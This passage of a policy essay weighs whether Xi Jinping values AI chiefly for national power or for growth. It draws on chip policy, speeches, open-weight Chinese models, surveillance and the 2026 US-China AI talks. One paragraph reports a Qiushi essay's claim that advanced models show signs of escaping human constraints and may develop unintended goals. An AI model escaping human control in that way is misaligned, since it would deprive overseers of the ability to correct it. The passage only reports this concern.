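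Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that the readout does not mention large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or AGI. Zheng's own field was computer vision, an older branch of AI. Toner added that the readout might only show how the leadership wanted to appear to outsiders. Her caution is sensible, since Xinhua seems to have cut two passages on risk from its account of the 2018 session. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought Chinese policymakers would tacitly support AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

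Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, came closest to the national-power reading when he wrote, "For Xi and the Politburo, game on for AI supremacy." He saw Xi's demand for Chinese chips and software as a direct response to American export controls and to a growing belief in Beijing that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it against China. He thought the leadership probably saw falling behind as an existential threat.

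Loke and Triolo agree more than it first appears. Loke also describes a competition with the United States, and thinks China hopes to win it. Triolo relies mostly on the passage about chips and Loke on the passages about applications, but Xi clearly meant both. They differ on what started the policy. In Triolo's account, it is largely a defensive reaction to American pressure, but the principle Loke cites dates from two years before the main chip controls of October 2022. Xi was already asking for self-reliance in 2018, so American controls can better explain why his demand is urgent than why he makes it.

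### Surveillance and policing

Government at home includes a good deal of surveillance. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products", and for monitoring platforms to help with criminal investigations, counter-terrorism and the management of neighbourhoods. The plan's section on public safety puts policing first but also covers food safety and earthquakes.

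Much of this was under way by the time Ding wrote in 2018. He reported that the Ministry of Public Security was building a facial recognition database said to be the world's largest, and was experimenting with extensive surveillance in Xinjiang, in the far west. Officials praised predictive policing, the use of data to guess where crime or unrest will occur. Singer and Sheehan describe widespread use of AI surveillance before 2020. The success of the companies that dominated facial recognition helped give the Party its confidence.

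Both readings tend to pass over surveillance, which has little to do with strength against other states and does not fit a picture of hospitals and productive factories. But keeping order is a domestic purpose, so surveillance belongs in the development reading, and "development" is too kind a word for some of what that reading covers. Growth and order may also conflict. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that putting AI into every part of society could bring enormous growth but also accelerate social unrest.

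### What "chiefly" leaves in dispute

The strongest reply to all this is Allen's argument that economic growth is itself a source of national power. The State Council linked the two in the 2017 plan, calling in one sentence for greater productive forces, "comprehensive national power, and national competitiveness." According to American Affairs' *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture*, Chinese leaders from Deng Xiaoping to Xi have shared this outlook, treating technological innovation as the key determinant of a nation's power.

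Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials but does not speak for the government, sees no conflict between supporting AI Plus and wanting to beat the United States. His essay *China's AI Strategy* contrasts America's hopes of a godlike machine with the practical Chinese path of AI Plus, in which AI improves efficiency in mines, ports, hospitals and "even battlefields". He thinks this is how China will prevail. He also wants the state to help sell cheap Chinese AI to developing countries, at a loss if necessary, to win their markets before the Americans do.

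The objection is right, and it rules out the simplest version of the development reading, which treats economic aims as an alternative to national power. But it does not establish the national-power reading, because governments also want growth to create jobs and pay for pensions, and a Party that does not face competitive elections has its own reasons to fear a slump.

Both sides can agree that Xi wants AI to make China richer, stronger and easier to govern. They disagree about which of these aims he would put first if they conflicted. Most AI policy doesn't force him to choose, but chip policy sometimes does. If Chinese companies can buy better American chips, using them will usually help growth sooner. Requiring companies to buy Chinese chips instead costs money now but makes the country harder to coerce later.

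## Where the two readings part and what the evidence shows

The national-power and development readings lead to different expectations on four subjects: chip policy, Xi's competitive vocabulary, the difference between what he tells Chinese and foreign audiences, and his recent warnings about the dangers of AI.

### Competitive vocabulary

If Xi valued AI chiefly for strength against other states, we would expect him to talk about it differently from technologies that matter less to that strength. The Politburo's October 2019 session on blockchain is a useful comparison. Xi made much the same demands there as he had at its session on AI a year earlier, and again used the phrase "commanding heights."

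Xi was more competitive about blockchain than about AI on one point, technical standards. In the 2023 compilation, he calls for work on blockchain standards so that China will have a stronger voice abroad and more power to make the rules, but he makes no such request in the excerpts on AI. He also told the Politburo that all the main countries were speeding up their blockchain plans. Then, as he had with AI, he moved on to schools, health care, pensions and city management.

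Xi has used "commanding heights" (制高点) when talking about many subjects. In August 2013 he told propaganda officials to occupy the commanding heights of communication, and in May 2019, while visiting a maker of rare-earth magnets, he told the company to seize the commanding heights of its industry. On that visit he called rare earths an "important strategic resource", almost the same description he had given AI seven months earlier.

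Xi did rank AI above blockchain. He said blockchain played "an important role" in technological change, whereas AI was the strategic technology leading the whole round. But we can't tell why from the label. A country that misses a technological revolution loses both growth and power, and Xi's historical examples involve both.

American officials use similar language. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The menu above the White House page *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists "Lead the World in AI" first among the administration's top priorities, ahead of the economy and national security. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理* that the United States treats AI as an important tool of national security, and that every major country sees it as a way to seize the commanding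 heights of future development.

Given this comparison, Xi's language can't be used to show that China is unusual. The language isn't necessarily harmless, though, since both governments may want AI chiefly for power.

Counting how often Xi uses the language of winning for AI, chips, quantum computing, biotechnology and blockchain, in full texts addressed to similar audiences, would do much to settle which reading is right. If he reserves that language for AI, the national-power reading would be stronger. If he uses it for whatever technology is on the agenda, commentators should stop citing it as evidence for that reading.

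### Chinese and foreign audiences

On 17 September 2018, six weeks before the Politburo session, Xi wrote to the first World AI Conference in Shanghai. He offered to work with other countries to develop AI, keep it safe and share the results, and mentioned exchanges of technology and data. He later spoke to the Politburo about winning the initiative in global science and technology competition.

A closer comparison is the letter Xi sent in May 2019 to the World Intelligence Congress, another Chinese technology conference with foreign guests. The letter repeats a passage from the Politburo speech, including the lists of forces driving AI and of AI's new features, but with two changes.

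| | To the Politburo, October 2018 | To the conference, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is influencing | The economy, social progress, and the structure of international politics and economics | The economy, social progress and global governance |
| What AI is for | Winning the initiative in global science and technology competition; advancing science, industry and productivity | Advancing science, industry and productivity |

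These edits look deliberate, and they give the national-power reading some support. The drafters seem to have considered competition a topic for domestic audiences, though it was hardly secret, since Xinhua had published the Politburo version. The edits show that the drafters expected foreigners to dislike talk of competition, but they would have expected this whether competition was Xi's main aim or a lesser one.

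Xi also made many of the same points to both audiences. In the September letter he said AI would help with high-quality development, public services and running cities, and that it raised problems of law, security, employment and ethics. He repeated all of this in October, so it is harder to dismiss as something he says only to please foreigners. A supporter of the national-power reading could answer that leaders repeat their least controversial aims everywhere and keep the others for closed meetings.

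Xi does not always soften his language abroad. In July 2018, while arguing that every country had an equal right to develop, he bluntly told a business forum of the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, that those who could not keep up with new technology would fall behind and be eliminated.

The best evidence for choosing between the two readings would be the full text of the 2018 speech, along with any instructions that ministries and the army received afterwards. The compilation's extra passages on risk, including the one that cites Hawking, suggest that Xinhua left out things Xi said. A passage on the armed forces or the United States in a complete text would support the national-power reading more than any number of public statements, and the lack of one would count against that reading.

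### Chips, money and open models

Beijing recently faced something close to the choice between growth now and independence later. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reported in January that the United States had relaxed its ban on exporting the H200, an advanced AI chip, and that Chinese officials had shunned the offer. Chinese companies still had trouble getting the best foreign chips, so more H200s would presumably have helped them.

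Turning down foreign chips is the best evidence for the national-power reading in China's recent conduct. It is not conclusive, because a government that cared only about growth might also refuse to rely on a supplier that could cut it off again. That fear was reasonable, since CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed fresh American curbs on AI chips among the threats to better relations when Xi and Trump met in November 2026. Refusing foreign chips also sends orders to Chinese chipmakers, which is ordinary industrial policy.

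Xi's advice on spending fits the development reading better. On 20 January 2026 he told ministers at the Central Party School that China "must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once" when developing new industries. According to Tom's Hardware, he wanted officials to bring new technology into existing industries and adapt it to local conditions. He had a practical reason for caution. China had built data centres that stood idle, and reports in July 2025 described a national plan to sell off the surplus. In the same session, however, he called for a "whole-of-nation" effort to remove technical bottlenecks, and a leader intent on beating the United States would also object to provinces wasting money on idle computers.

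In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July speech to the World AI Conference, Xi (2026) put the core industries of China's "smart economy" at more than 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan had set 1 trillion yuan as the 2030 target for the core AI industry. If the two categories are the same, China met the target about four years early, but "smart economy" may well cover more. Xi chose to boast about industrial output and smart devices in people's homes, as we would expect on the development reading, though he was unlikely to boast about weapons to foreign guests.

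He did not say how much the state spends on AI or what share goes to the army. Stokes cited a study of 343 military contracts, which shows what kinds of AI the army was buying but cannot show whether the state would cut civilian programmes to buy more. The AI Plus targets for adoption somewhat support the development reading.

The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is hard to explain on the national-power reading. Zhou Li describes three leading Chinese models of 2026: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. All three companies published their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so companies and universities anywhere can run the models on their own machines without paying a licence fee. In Shanghai, Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing." If he valued AI chiefly as an advantage over rivals, it would be strange for him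 to let Chinese companies give it to them.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China offers an explanation in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech. She writes that the popularity of these models is a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology. She may be right about the opportunity, but companies also publish weights to win customers and attract developers. Zhou presents the practice as the companies' own strategy.

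China's open models may not stay open. Schaefer notes that training costs are rising and that stronger models are more dangerous to release. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions press reports that China might restrict access to some of its open models, and says it is unclear whether the concern is safety or leaking know-how.

Any such restrictions would support the national-power reading if they kept the models from foreigners while letting Chinese companies use them freely. The clearest test on chips would be a long period in which China could reliably buy good American ones. If Beijing still made companies use slower Chinese chips, and accepted lower growth as a result, it would be hard to say that growth came first. Budget figures that separated military from civilian AI would also help, but only if they showed what the government cut when money was short.

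### Rivalry and worry about AI

Xi's statements in 2026 suggest that he sees no contradiction between wanting to win in AI and asking for restraint, so his warnings about it are weak evidence against the national-power reading.

In his January remarks at the Party School, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", compared it with the industrial revolution and asked for faster progress in Chinese technology. According to Arcesati, he warned a Politburo study session the same month about losing control of future technologies in general.

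In Shanghai on 17 July, he applied the warning to AI. He asked how people would "get along with thinking machines", and said AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" that is "always under human control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and measures to "forestall loss of control". He wanted AI to run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse.

Much of the speech was also about rivalry, though Xi did not name any rival. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system.

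The specialists DigiChina consulted were unsure what to make of Xi's concern about safety. Arcesati had not known Xi to speak of losing control of AI specifically before, but she pointed out that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She did not think the speech showed that China's leaders shared many AI safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended. The best sign that they might share it was Xi's distinction between "inherent" risks, which could include flaws in a model's design, and "secondary" ones.

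Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group attributes the change to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the most general models as a distant problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". Schaefer sees the new organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over the rules for AI. Johanna Costigan thinks Beijing was appealing to countries without advanced AI companies of their own, and doubts that China would put its promises of equality above its political preferences.

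Lu's timing is only partly right, because Xi was worried about AI well before Chinese models came close to the American ones. He apparently asked for an early-warning system in 2018, and in January 2019 he told senior officials to speed up laws on AI, gene editing and drones, according to the compilation. But the concern that AI itself might escape control seems new in his speeches, and it appeared when Lu's explanation would predict.

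The most alarming language appeared in November in Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, begins by calling AI the strategic technology leading a new round of change, which repeats Xi's April 2025 wording exactly, and says AI is reshaping the international balance of power. The essay warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. It also warns that errors by military AI could quickly escalate a conflict.

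Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries" for hindering cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment through repeated export controls and exclusive clubs. The essay proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. So a writer in the Party's own journal can treat AI as a source of power, a danger to everyone and a reason to complain about the United States, all in one article.

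jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same post adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, that the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Editors evidently did not regret the passage, because Qiushi's website ran it again on 27 November.

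### The talks with the United States

Xi and Trump discussed AI twice that autumn, and officials' remarks went further than the published Chinese accounts. After their talks at the White House on 24 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs quoted Xi as saying that the two countries "may have competition, but they may cooperate even more" (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). He wanted them to keep talking about AI's risks and benefits, prevent its misuse and keep it under human control.

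Two days later both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

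Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi asks for better coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua still used the term "artificial intelligence". The article doesn't mention military AI or any new agreement on AI. That day's Euronews headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), put the two leaders on opposite sides.

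The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but his account is weak evidence of a Chinese commitment until Beijing publishes something similar.

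The talks fit both readings. Rivals often try to limit the dangers of a contest they still want to win, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. A government that cared most about growth would also want to avoid an AI disaster.

We could tell how much weight Xi gives to risk only if he gave something up to reduce it, such as by delaying a leading Chinese model that failed a safety test or agreeing to limits on military AI that the other side could check. Even then, we would learn that he feared AI more than falling behind, but not whether he wants it mainly for power or for growth.
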